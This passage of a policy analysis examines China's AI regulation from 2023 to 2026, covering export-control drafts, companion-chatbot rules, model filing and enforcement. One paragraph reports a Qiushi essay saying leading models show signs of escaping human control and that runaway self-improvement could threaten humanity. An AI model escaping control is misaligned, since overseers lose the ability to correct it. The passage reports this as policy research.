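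DeepSeek's R1 model restored official confidence in early 2025, while the economy stayed weak. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as the first time since 2017 that these two factors had moved in opposite directions, and leaves open which would prevail. Some early signs pointed towards tighter control. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. But the CAC was also approving chatbots faster. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed filing, up from 64 in 2023. One possible reason is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less political damage than a viral post.

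Before 2025 many developers were largely free to set their own policies on frontier safety. The history suggests that they may now hesitate to depart from what they believe the party wants. That could make developers slower to publish alarming test results, but it could also lead careless developers to test their models if officials came to favour such tests.

### How well confidence and growth fit the record

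The government's confidence in the economy fits the record better than growth itself does. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3%, lower than the 3.1% in 2022 that supposedly forced the government to relax. Regulators halted Ant's share sale before the economy rebounded in 2021. They may well have expected the rebound, but then they were acting on their expectations, which annual growth figures do not measure.

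Growth and confidence had arguably diverged once before, from 2017 to 2020, when growth was steady but leaders thought China was behind. Rules stayed light in those years, which suggests that confidence matters more than growth. Another possible explanation is that regulators had fewer AI products to worry about in 2017. The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms once hundreds of millions of people were getting news and shopping suggestions from these algorithms.

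In April 2023 both factors favoured leniency, but the CAC still wrote a strict draft. Companies, scholars and other parts of the government then pushed for a softer text. A weak economy may therefore affect which agency prevails without changing the CAC's own preferences, much as the theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict. A developer dealing only with the CAC should not expect leniency just because growth is poor.

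A policy history can establish the order of events and the reasons officials gave for them, but not what would have happened otherwise. This one covers a single country with two clear turning points, in 2020 and 2022, and it draws the boundaries between eras in hindsight. Xi Jinping was in power throughout, so comparisons within the period cannot separate his preferences from the circumstances. The crackdown also coincided with Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality and with the party's centenary in 2021, either of which could have made officials stricter regardless of how fast the economy was growing.

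### Zhang's account of law as a signal

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government used the 2023 rules largely to reassure the industry, although many observers saw them as slowing Chinese AI. She builds on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who pointed out that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by letting people know what to expect and giving them a common point to coordinate around.

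Zhang thinks this matters especially in China because of how the state works. Officials answer to their superiors, so they enforce a vague law according to the leadership's current priorities. Ministries often contradict one another, and a finished law that several of them have signed is good evidence of which side won. The government also uses new rules to launch enforcement campaigns. On 2 November 2020, for example, four financial regulators published draft rules on online lending. Ant's share sale was halted the next day, and draft antitrust guidelines for platforms followed about a week later. Regulators in other fields took this as a signal to open their own cases.

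A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have tightened control of the offshore companies through which Chinese internet firms raise foreign money. The final law of 2019 did not mention these companies, and many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the arrangement.

Zhang finds that China strictly controls information in AI but regulates almost everything else about it in ways that favour industry. The final generative AI rules exempted research and services sold only to businesses. Two weeks after the rules took effect, 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, had approval to launch. By January 2024 more than 40 models had been approved, and lawyers told Zhang that many developers now needed only to register with a local CAC office. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture that a user had made with an image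 generator. The judge later said that such protection would encourage people to use AI.

She attributes this leniency partly to the state's stake in the industry as investor, supplier and customer, and partly to the 2023 slump and competition with the United States. She admits that the signal is weak over the long term, because the government called the measures "interim" and can replace them.

If Zhang is right, developers should study official priorities more closely than the text of the rules. They would spend heavily on filtering political content and treat vague duties about other risks lightly until officials showed that they cared about them. Graylin and colleagues encountered a similar attitude in Shanghai in 2026.

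Zhang's warning about accidents rests on the same habit of looking to superiors for direction. She expects the government to act decisively once a danger from AI is obvious. But because the dangers are uncertain and regulators wait for instructions, it may be too late to reverse the harm by the time senior leaders understand it. She compares this with the handling of Covid-19, the energy shortages of 2021 and the property crisis. Competition between developers adds to the risk, and she notes that some leading Chinese models of the time had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities.

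The comparison is plausible, but none of those crises involved AI. The warning is also hard to refute, because someone who believed that risk was building up would also expect years without an accident. Zhang points out that China had 238 large models by January 2024 and only about 40 had approval. This gap shows how narrow the rules were, though a model used only inside a factory may be safe. A better test of the warning is whether officials write rules about severe risks before a disaster, and by 2026 they had started to.

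### Growth and AI Plus in 2026

The mismatch between confidence and growth has lasted. China's economy grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, near the bottom of the official target of 4.5% to 5%, according to Financial Express' *China’s economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). Quarterly growth went from 5% to 4.3% and then 4.5%. Exports rose by 16.4%, but retail sales rose by only 1.1%. Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026) reports that property investment fell by 20.6% and total fixed-asset investment by 7.2%.

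AI is one of the few areas where officials can look for growth. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described the AI Plus programme as a rallying cry that assigned no responsibilities, leaving provinces to work out their own. Liaoning, in the north-eastern rust belt, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The programme now has national targets for the spread of smart devices and agents. KBC's *China releases guidelines for AI metrology capacity building* notes that the five-year plan published in March 2026 calls for the programme to be carried out in full.

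Progress is hard to judge because the published figures measure other things. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI. In the same newspaper's *China’s new growth drivers gain ground* (2026), a statistics official credits high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services with over 40% of the year's growth. These sectors cover far more than AI, but their share of growth helps explain why officials would avoid a safety rule that stopped companies from deploying agents.

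The May 2026 joint policy on agents fits this situation because it guided developers without binding them. One would have expected binding rules sooner from confidence alone, and less attention to control from weak growth alone. Zhang's account fits the case better, because three agencies with different aims agreed on one text and developers could start adjusting to it. However, that account is harder to prove wrong because it allows for both strictness and leniency.

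### The draft export controls of October 2026

The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover certain tools that generate malicious code, agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive class of data. The clearest English summary is *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin.

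For large models, a developer would need a licence to send core technology abroad, including weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

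The first threshold would cover no Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build models with very many parameters but activate only a small share of them for each task. A parameter threshold therefore covers more of the leading Chinese models than an operations threshold, but developers could design models to stay just under it.

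The ranking condition is much vaguer. It doesn't specify who does the ranking, and the measures that ChinaTalk lists include usage, training efficiency and safety performance. On a literal reading, a developer could need a licence because its model ranked eighth in the world for safety. That would give developers a small but perverse reason to avoid outside safety evaluations, though the ministries could easily remove it from the final text.

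The proposed export controls have broad exceptions. According to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which carries the Commerce Ministry's answers in full, foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or an API (a connection that lets their software query the model on the developer's servers). Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Developers could get an automatic licence if they used their own overseas cloud or released their technology as open source. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

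Nobody yet knows how automatic the licences would be in practice. The ministry says that exporters could generally report and ship at once. But Colville points out that China has no established procedure of this kind for technology, and that automatic licences for importing goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases for now, since open models are part of its strategy, but that it has also created a way to delay or block them later. That seems right, because a ministry that can see every major release in advance could stop one just by slowing down the paperwork.

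### How developers responded

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that made developers register exports before the list was final, and suggests that officials want better data before deciding what to license. Developers must judge for themselves whether a transfer counts. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture open-source releases.

The Business Times reported in its headline that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won "approval", but the state-linked post it quotes refers to completing registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is a different procedure from obtaining an export licence. MiniMax said that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The companies made their disclosures to the ministry, while the public learned that the registration process existed and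 that two companies had completed it.

Companies' comments on the draft seem to have had some effect. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that, in the same post, two Beijing lawyers said officials had adjusted the technical thresholds since a version some months earlier, and that the published text reflected several of the companies' concerns. It also said the ministry had given more detail about what it would leave alone than about what it would control. This largely fits Zhang's description of signalling. Investors seem to have responded to the signal. MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% on 23 October and those of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, by more than 8%, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Both had been falling for months, though, and a one-day rise can have several causes.

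The exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to release models sooner. ChinaTalk notes that a company could avoid licensing for a very large model by releasing it before the list becomes final. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which Colville thinks the new rules might cover, though DeepSeek may have planned that date long before. If developers bring releases forward because of a measure the government justifies on safety grounds, they will have less time for safety testing, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

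### Safety, advantage and rivalry in one list

The Commerce Ministry's safety reasons are convincing for some entries. The ban on certain malicious-code tools responds to a capability that models have only recently gained, and officials might have proposed it regardless of growth or confidence. The same package restricts methods for making solar cells and memory chips, which have nothing to do with losing control of AI.

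Those entries fit the confidence explanation better. A country has little reason to stop technology from leaving until it has technology that others want. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say that China used to depend on importing technology and now exports it as well. When Beijing added battery technologies to the list a year earlier, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, read the change as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them, in its translation *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Concern about growth may explain the exceptions, since with consumers spending so little, the government would be reluctant to obstruct companies that sell abroad.

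Rivalry with the United States explains much of the same evidence. Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. According to the Associated Press story *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by Boston 25 News, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but later lifted the restriction. In the same story, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the Chinese draft as a response to Western controls. China's Commerce Ministry denies targeting any country, but cites other major economies' controls as a precedent. The limit of 10²⁶ operations also matches one in a 2023 US executive order.

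However, the draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was showing that steadier relations would not stop it from acting. The list would also give the government a new tool for disputes like the one over Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would need an export licence under the draft. Founders who hope to sell to a foreign buyer now have to consider this long before they receive an offer.

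### The statements of November 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the planning agency, promised faster legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation. According to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, Wang said that developers and operators must manage risks better and be open about safety hazards, incidents and security flaws. He also offered transition periods, trial schemes in which companies could experiment and correct mistakes, and continued support for open AI until 2030.

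This came from the agency that had favored growth when the generative AI rules were softened in 2023. Its support for disclosure might mean that economic planners now regard safety as a condition of wide adoption, or that they want to write the rules before the CAC does. Either way, it was a promise, and the government has made similar ones before. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and then delayed it. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that a vice-minister of justice again promised comprehensive legislation in May 2026.

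The same month, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It described leading models as already showing signs of escaping human control and acknowledged that runaway self-improvement could put humanity's survival at risk. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest wording on the subject to appear in such an authoritative publication. The obvious reason for the wording is that models have become more capable. Growth figures don't explain it, though an essay on global governance may also have been written with foreign governments in mind.

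Late in November the National Data Administration published draft guidance that closely follows the pattern Zhang described in 2024. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), AI companies must not generate content that endangers national security or runs against mainstream values, but a company that has followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could face reduced liability or none. If officials count tests for dangerous capabilities among those precautions, developers would have a commercial reason to run them.

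The coming year could provide a fairer test of the growth explanation than past years have. A bank strategist quoted by Free Press Journal warns that the recovery may weaken in 2027. If it does and the planning agency's disclosure duties still become binding, weak growth will have mattered less than the Carnegie Endowment supposed. If the duties are dropped instead, while companies get the transition periods and trial schemes, its explanation will be considerably more convincing.

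## How developers bargain over rules, comply with them and withdraw products

The CAC usually publishes a draft of an AI rule, takes comments for about a month and issues the final text some months later. In between, companies, scholars and other ministries can press for changes. Comparing the two texts shows what changed, but rarely who asked for it. News reports and filing records give some idea of what developers did once the rule applied to them.

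### Who feeds into the rules

Top leaders set general priorities, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the platform companies did most to shape China's AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reached this conclusion by following the terms and requirements in the finished rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis back to their origins.

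Both sets of rules began with the party's worry about online content. The news app Toutiao used algorithms to choose stories for its readers, which made it harder for the party to set a single narrative. Others then added their own concerns. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms exploited couriers and put them in danger, and within a year of the outcry the draft rules included provisions on how algorithms schedule work. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more ominous "deepfakes". This was a modest win, because the rules covered far more than the face-swap videos that had first alarmed officials.

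Chen and Xu argue in *State, Society, and Market* that regulators, companies and society together produce the norms of Chinese AI governance. Their paper sorts laws, policy papers, industry codes and company statements by policy area, actor, norm and tool, and examines two cases, protecting minors from addiction and regulating content. China's anti-addiction system dates from 2005 and now covers games, short videos and generative AI. In Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds*, Chen says companies restrict their products before anyone orders them to because they want to avoid breaking the censorship laws and know that angry parents will take an app away from their children.

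Company documents cannot show whether a company acted in response to concerned parents or out of fear of the censor, since it would rather credit the parents. Chen also accepts that the study did not measure how much power companies and citizens have. The study shows that they take part in making the rules, but not that they get what they want.

Companies sometimes refuse to comply. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recalls in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* that Alibaba and Tencent would not give their customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to the Financial Times. The data was valuable, and officials did not force the companies to share it at the time. But in September 2021, at the height of the crackdown on platforms, the consumer-credit service of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group announced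 that it would supply data to the central bank's credit database.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which nobody can do for billions of web pages. A developer that had screened its data carefully could still have broken the rule because of one false document. The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, instead requires developers to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects, so they have to show that they made a serious effort.

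The draft also gave developers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden output. The final version kept retraining as a remedy but dropped the deadline. The final measures probably do reflect feedback from different stakeholders, as PwC (2023) wrote, but the CAC did not publish the comments it received.

The measures did not specify how developers should check their data, so TC260 set out the checks in a security standard. Its first draft, in October 2023, told developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and not to train on data from them. ChinAI notes that later drafts dropped the blacklist. Developers then had less record-keeping to do, but most of the screening remained, because the February 2024 version still barred them from using a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.

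Developers gained more from another clause in the standard, which let them train on users' conversations by default as long as users could reach the opt-out switch within four clicks of the main screen. Two years later the CAC tried to reverse that default for AI companions.

### The companion AI draft and its critics

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, and took comments until 25 January. Officials were worried about addiction and suicide. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that China had not had a highly publicised case of its own, and that policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death.

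The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It also required them to get each user's "separate consent" before training a model on that user's conversations. This means the user must agree to that specific use of the data, and accepting the company's general terms of service does not count.

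This clause drew the strongest objections. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, by an analyst at a Chinese technology company, argued that the requirement would make such data almost impossible to obtain, when good training data was already scarce. In a commentary translated by ChinAI, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, showed readers the setting that controls training data in ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and asked whether they would agree if the same request popped up as soon as they opened the app. Suppose 5% of users ever change a privacy setting. A developer would then have data from 95% of users if the setting were on by default, and from 5% if it were off by default.

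The analyst also complained that nobody knew how to check whether a dataset reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture", as the draft required. Parents could have a child's chat history deleted, even over the firm objections of a 15-year-old who would lose years of conversation with a virtual companion. The analyst also found it unclear whether an ordinary chatbot counted as a companion. Singer and Sheehan thought the definition could cover nearly every public chatbot but doubted that the CAC would go so far, because regulators had spent three years making compliance easier to protect China's competitiveness. They called the consent clause a prime candidate for softening or removal.

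TC260 had meanwhile asked for contributions to an accompanying standard, and the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, one of its members, proposed a test for emotional interaction. A conversation would count if at least two of these conditions held:

- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises changes its answers.
- It replies in a structured, empathetic style.

### Ding's prediction against the final text

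Ding expected the final rules to differ meaningfully from the draft, as had happened with the generative AI rules. Ding singled out only one clause for weakening, the requirement that training data reflect core socialist values, because Ding thought it would be very hard to enforce.

The CAC issued the final rules on 10 April 2026 together with the planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The table compares Huanqiu's full text of the draft with a complete translation of the final rules by City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm.

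| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human traits and interact emotionally | Only services with sustained emotional interaction; customer service, work, study and research tools without it fall outside | Softer |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only where the data is sensitive personal information | Softer |
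| Values in training data | Datasets must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional culture | Data must fit core socialist values and come from lawful sources | Slightly softer |
| Talk of suicide | A human takes over; provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and makes the same contact | Softer |
| Serious dangers | Provider limits or stops service to the user, keeps records and reports to the authorities | Provider limits or stops a dangerous service and keeps records | Softer |
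| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and prominent risk warnings | Softer |
| Children | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives under 18; guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 | Stricter on intimate services, looser on others for ages 14 to 17 |
| Contact details | Guardian or emergency contact for minors and older users | Age, and a guardian or emergency contact, for users in general | Stricter |
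| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders, suspension | The same, plus fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

Ding was right about the general direction but largely wrong about the clause on values. Developers no longer have to find data that reflects traditional culture, but the core socialist values remain. (Ding placed the requirement in Article 6 of the draft, but it was in Article 10. Article 6 only encouraged companies to build a wider "ecosystem" in line with those values.) A duty that is hard to enforce can still be useful to regulators because they can invoke it after a model produces embarrassing output. The outcome also fits Zhang's account of strict information control.

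Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, similarly found the final version firmer on children but softer overall, without several requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The final text also omits the provision that the analyst at Geopolitechs had attacked, which would have given parents the right to demand the deletion of a child's chats.

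The change to the consent clause was probably worth the most money. China's Personal Information Protection Law has required separate consent for handling sensitive personal information since 2021, so the new clause adds little to developers' existing duties, though its practical effect is harder to judge. The law treats medical details, religious beliefs, financial accounts and all data about children under 14 as sensitive. People tell AI companions about their illnesses and debts, so a developer must either separate such passages from the rest or ask every user for consent. The law firm Han Kun warned in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) that companies might have to change their usual opt-out arrangements.

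The removal of the reporting duty attracted less attention, but it matters more for disclosure. Under the draft, a provider that found a user in serious danger would have had to tell the authorities. Providers must still send safety assessments to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch a service and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Those assessments cover how the provider handles emergencies in general, so officials may learn of a pattern of incidents much later than under the draft.

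### Why the text changed

The companies may have lobbied successfully for milder rules, but other ministries also had the opportunity to influence the text. The CAC alone drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and AI companions, then issued them with three, two and four other bodies respectively. The final companion rules renamed the "service regulation" chapter "service promotion and regulation" and added childcare to the list of uses that the state encourages. The AI Plus policy had already called for faster development of companion AI, so the planning agency had its own reasons to want a milder text, as the theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict.

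Some clauses were also impractical, for reasons officials could have worked out without ByteDance's help. Doubao has about 345 million monthly users. If one in 10,000 mentioned suicide in a month, ByteDance would need trained people ready to enter about 34,500 conversations. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by Singer and Sheehan, warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.

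The consent clause is better evidence of commercial influence. A permission pop-up is easy to build, and critics objected that users would say no. Officials who narrowed the clause were therefore protecting the supply of training data, either because companies had asked them to or because they wanted strong Chinese models themselves. The published record doesn't show which, since companies can make their case in private and the public critics were a compliance manager and an anonymous analyst, neither speaking for a developer. The CAC may also have asked for more than it wanted so that it could make concessions.

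The final rules did not give developers clarity. Dong and Wang, two legal scholars writing in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal in 2026, complain that the rules still define their main concepts poorly and do not make clear which companies they bind. The scholars propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers of companions.

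### The closures of July 2026

Tencent removed the companion characters from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, according to *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026). On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that its custom-character feature would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. A day later, Alibaba announced that its Qwen app would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* (The Decoder) gives the same dates. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), written in October, confirms that all three closures went ahead but gives 15 July as Alibaba's date. NetEase, a games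 company, announced that it would close Miaoshi, an app that offered only companions.

Maynard points out that the apps were removing companion characters. Some headlines said they were removing "agents", which suggests AI that carries out tasks, but the Chinese word covers both kinds of product.

Users had created more than eight million characters on Doubao alone, according to IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'*. Doubao gave its users until mid-October to save their conversations, while Qwen's users were due to lose theirs when the feature was removed. Some people publicly mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Some parents were relieved, which fits Chen's point about families as customers.

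ByteDance's notice explained the closure only as an adjustment of product functions. The timing makes the rules a much more likely reason, and Chinese state media said the closures were about compliance. But the rules did not ban companions for adults. The companies could have kept the feature by checking ages, assessing the risks and building the required safeguards, but they chose to withdraw it, at least for now.

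The ban on virtual partners for minors probably explains much of this. If an app lets users invent characters, a 16-year-old can create a girlfriend in a few sentences, and the provider is responsible. Checking millions of characters for virtual partners would be slow, and companies had little idea what an inspector would count as "sustained emotional interaction".

ByteDance did not leave the business, however. Its notice sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. This partly transferred risk from Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, to a smaller product, since Doubao can continue operating if regulators suspend Maoxiang. Moving the characters did not guarantee strict compliance either. Roeingh found that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" require age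 verification, and that it can rely on users to identify themselves as minors.

### Filing, step by step

Most developers meet the CAC through filing rather than through a dispute over a draft. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* gives the most practical account of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer checks whether it has to file. A tool that only a company's own staff use is exempt.
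2. It writes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages on the sources of its training data and its security measures.
3. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The list covers 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.
4. It tests the model on a bank of questions. The model must answer some acceptably, refuse others and avoid refusing ordinary ones. TC260's standard of 2024 asks for at least 2,000 questions, but ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report of banks of 20,000 to 70,000.
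5. It submits everything to the local cyberspace office and waits, typically for two to five months. After a rejection it may have to start again, and the whole process can then take a year.

The standard also requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. Nearly all of this work concerns content safety.

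ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings, including 67 by Alibaba, 28 by the server manufacturer Inspur, ten by Huawei and three by DeepSeek. The total is much higher than the 302 generative AI services that completed filing in 2023 and 2024 because it includes registered algorithms as well as chatbots.

Some businesses now sell help with the process. ChinaTalk's reporter posed as a Peking University student whose start-up had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for quotes. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for a full generative AI filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and to refund the money if the CAC rejected the application. Several suggested that they knew how reviewers think. Sellers have an interest in making the process sound difficult, but the refund offer suggests that the seller who made it expects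 most applications to succeed.

Larger firms, including RealAI and BotSmart, sell testing and monitoring as well as paperwork services, and Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have similar offerings. BotSmart put China's AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk thinks these figures are inflated and notes that companies building on an approved open model have less left to prove.

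Alibaba and a five-person team in a university incubator face the same formal requirements. For Alibaba, the 80,000 yuan fee and the long report are trivial. A small team may be able to afford the fee, but it has to pay salaries for four months before it can launch, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. In 2023 most of the industry had to wait while the CAC finished its rules, so the delay gave no company much of an advantage. Now newcomers wait while approved services keep operating, which gives established developers a reason to support the system, even though they sometimes complain about it. Many cities now require filing before they will consider a company for subsidies, so some small firms can recover part of the cost.

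### What a fine and a suspension are worth

Under the final companion rules, regulators start with warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem, and can stop a service from registering new users. If the provider refuses to comply, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings, and remove those that break the rules.

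In a simple model, a firm complies if

*C < p × (F + S)*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that regulators detect a violation, *F* is the fine and *S* is what the firm would lose from a suspension. The numbers below are invented for illustration, apart from the fine, which is the legal maximum.

| Illustrative figures | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (*C*) | 20 million yuan | 300,000 yuan |
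| Chance of detection (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Fine (*F*) | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Loss from suspension (*S*) | 500 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Expected penalty, *p × (F + S)* | 50.02 million yuan | 120,000 yuan |
| Cheaper choice | Comply | Break the rule |

The fine accounts for 20,000 yuan, or 0.04%, of the large firm's expected penalty of 50.02 million yuan. Without the threat of suspension, the firm would save money by ignoring the rule, and the maximum fine would have to be a thousand times higher to make compliance worthwhile. The fine makes up a sixth of the small firm's expected penalty. Small firms also have less to lose from a suspension, so they may take more risks even though compliance costs them less in absolute terms.

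A firm can also withdraw the product. If the companion feature earned the large firm 10 million yuan over the same period, the firm would lose 10 million by complying and about 40 million by breaking the rule. Closing the feature would cost it only the profit it gave up. This may explain why, in July 2026, companies with very large apps gave up a popular feature that the law still allowed them to offer.

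The model assumes that every violation regulators detect ends in suspension, but the rules generally give a provider a chance to correct the problem first. If only one detected violation in 20 led to suspension, the large firm's expected loss would fall to about 2.5 million yuan, and waiting for a warning would be much cheaper than complying in advance. The government also has reason to hesitate before suspending an app with hundreds of millions of users while it is trying to spread AI through the economy. How much the threat of suspension deters a large developer therefore depends on whether its managers believe officials would carry it out. They probably do, given how the government treated Ant Group and Didi.

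The cap of 200,000 yuan applies only where no other law sets a penalty, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A developer that trains on sensitive conversations without consent could be fined under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. For misuse of data, at least, a fine alone can be large enough to frighten a large company. In 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan for data violations.

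### Enforcement by campaign

The chance of detection changes during the year because the CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns, short bursts of inspection and punishment on a chosen theme. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included services that had skipped filing. By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 pieces of content. Platforms in Shanghai took down agents that spring as part of this campaign. In September the CAC started a two-month campaign against "negative" content about life in China and threatened social media apps such as Weibo with strict punishments, according to Northeastern University.

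In the illustrative example, the small firm breaks the rule when the chance of detection is below 25%. If a campaign raises the chance from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises to 600,000 yuan and the firm complies. When the campaign ends, the firm may stop complying if the safeguards are expensive to run. A developer that has completed its filing saves nothing by undoing it, so campaigns should have a more lasting effect on registration than on daily work such as moderating conversations.

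The published totals are a poor measure of either. A count of 3,500 products could include thousands of trivial mini-programs and no major model, and officials who must report results to their superiors have a reason to pick easy targets. An inspector can spot a missing label or filing number within minutes, but testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes experts and computing power. A campaign of this kind therefore puts little pressure on a developer that neglects such risks.

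Companion apps are easier to inspect. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an online digest that is weak evidence on its own, reports that in April 2026 the CAC penalised Maoxiang and two other services for failing to label AI-generated content properly. An inspector could test Maoxiang's age checks just as easily, by opening an account as a 15-year-old and asking for a virtual girlfriend. If the CAC announced a campaign on children and AI companions, ByteDance would have good reason to tighten those checks before inspections began.

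## State investment, subsidies and contracts: studies of individual companies

Officials can inspect or suspend any developer with a public service. The state is also a shareholder, funder or customer of many developers, which gives officials quieter ways to influence them. Research on individual companies gives mixed evidence on whether these companies simply do as they are told, and most of it measures ownership or software output rather than compliance with safety rules. Hadfield and Clark (2026) take a simpler view in *Regulatory Markets*, an article proposing that governments license private companies to regulate AI. They remark in passing that limited government influence over industry is a problem for democratic market economies but not for state-capitalist ones like China's.

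### The state as shareholder

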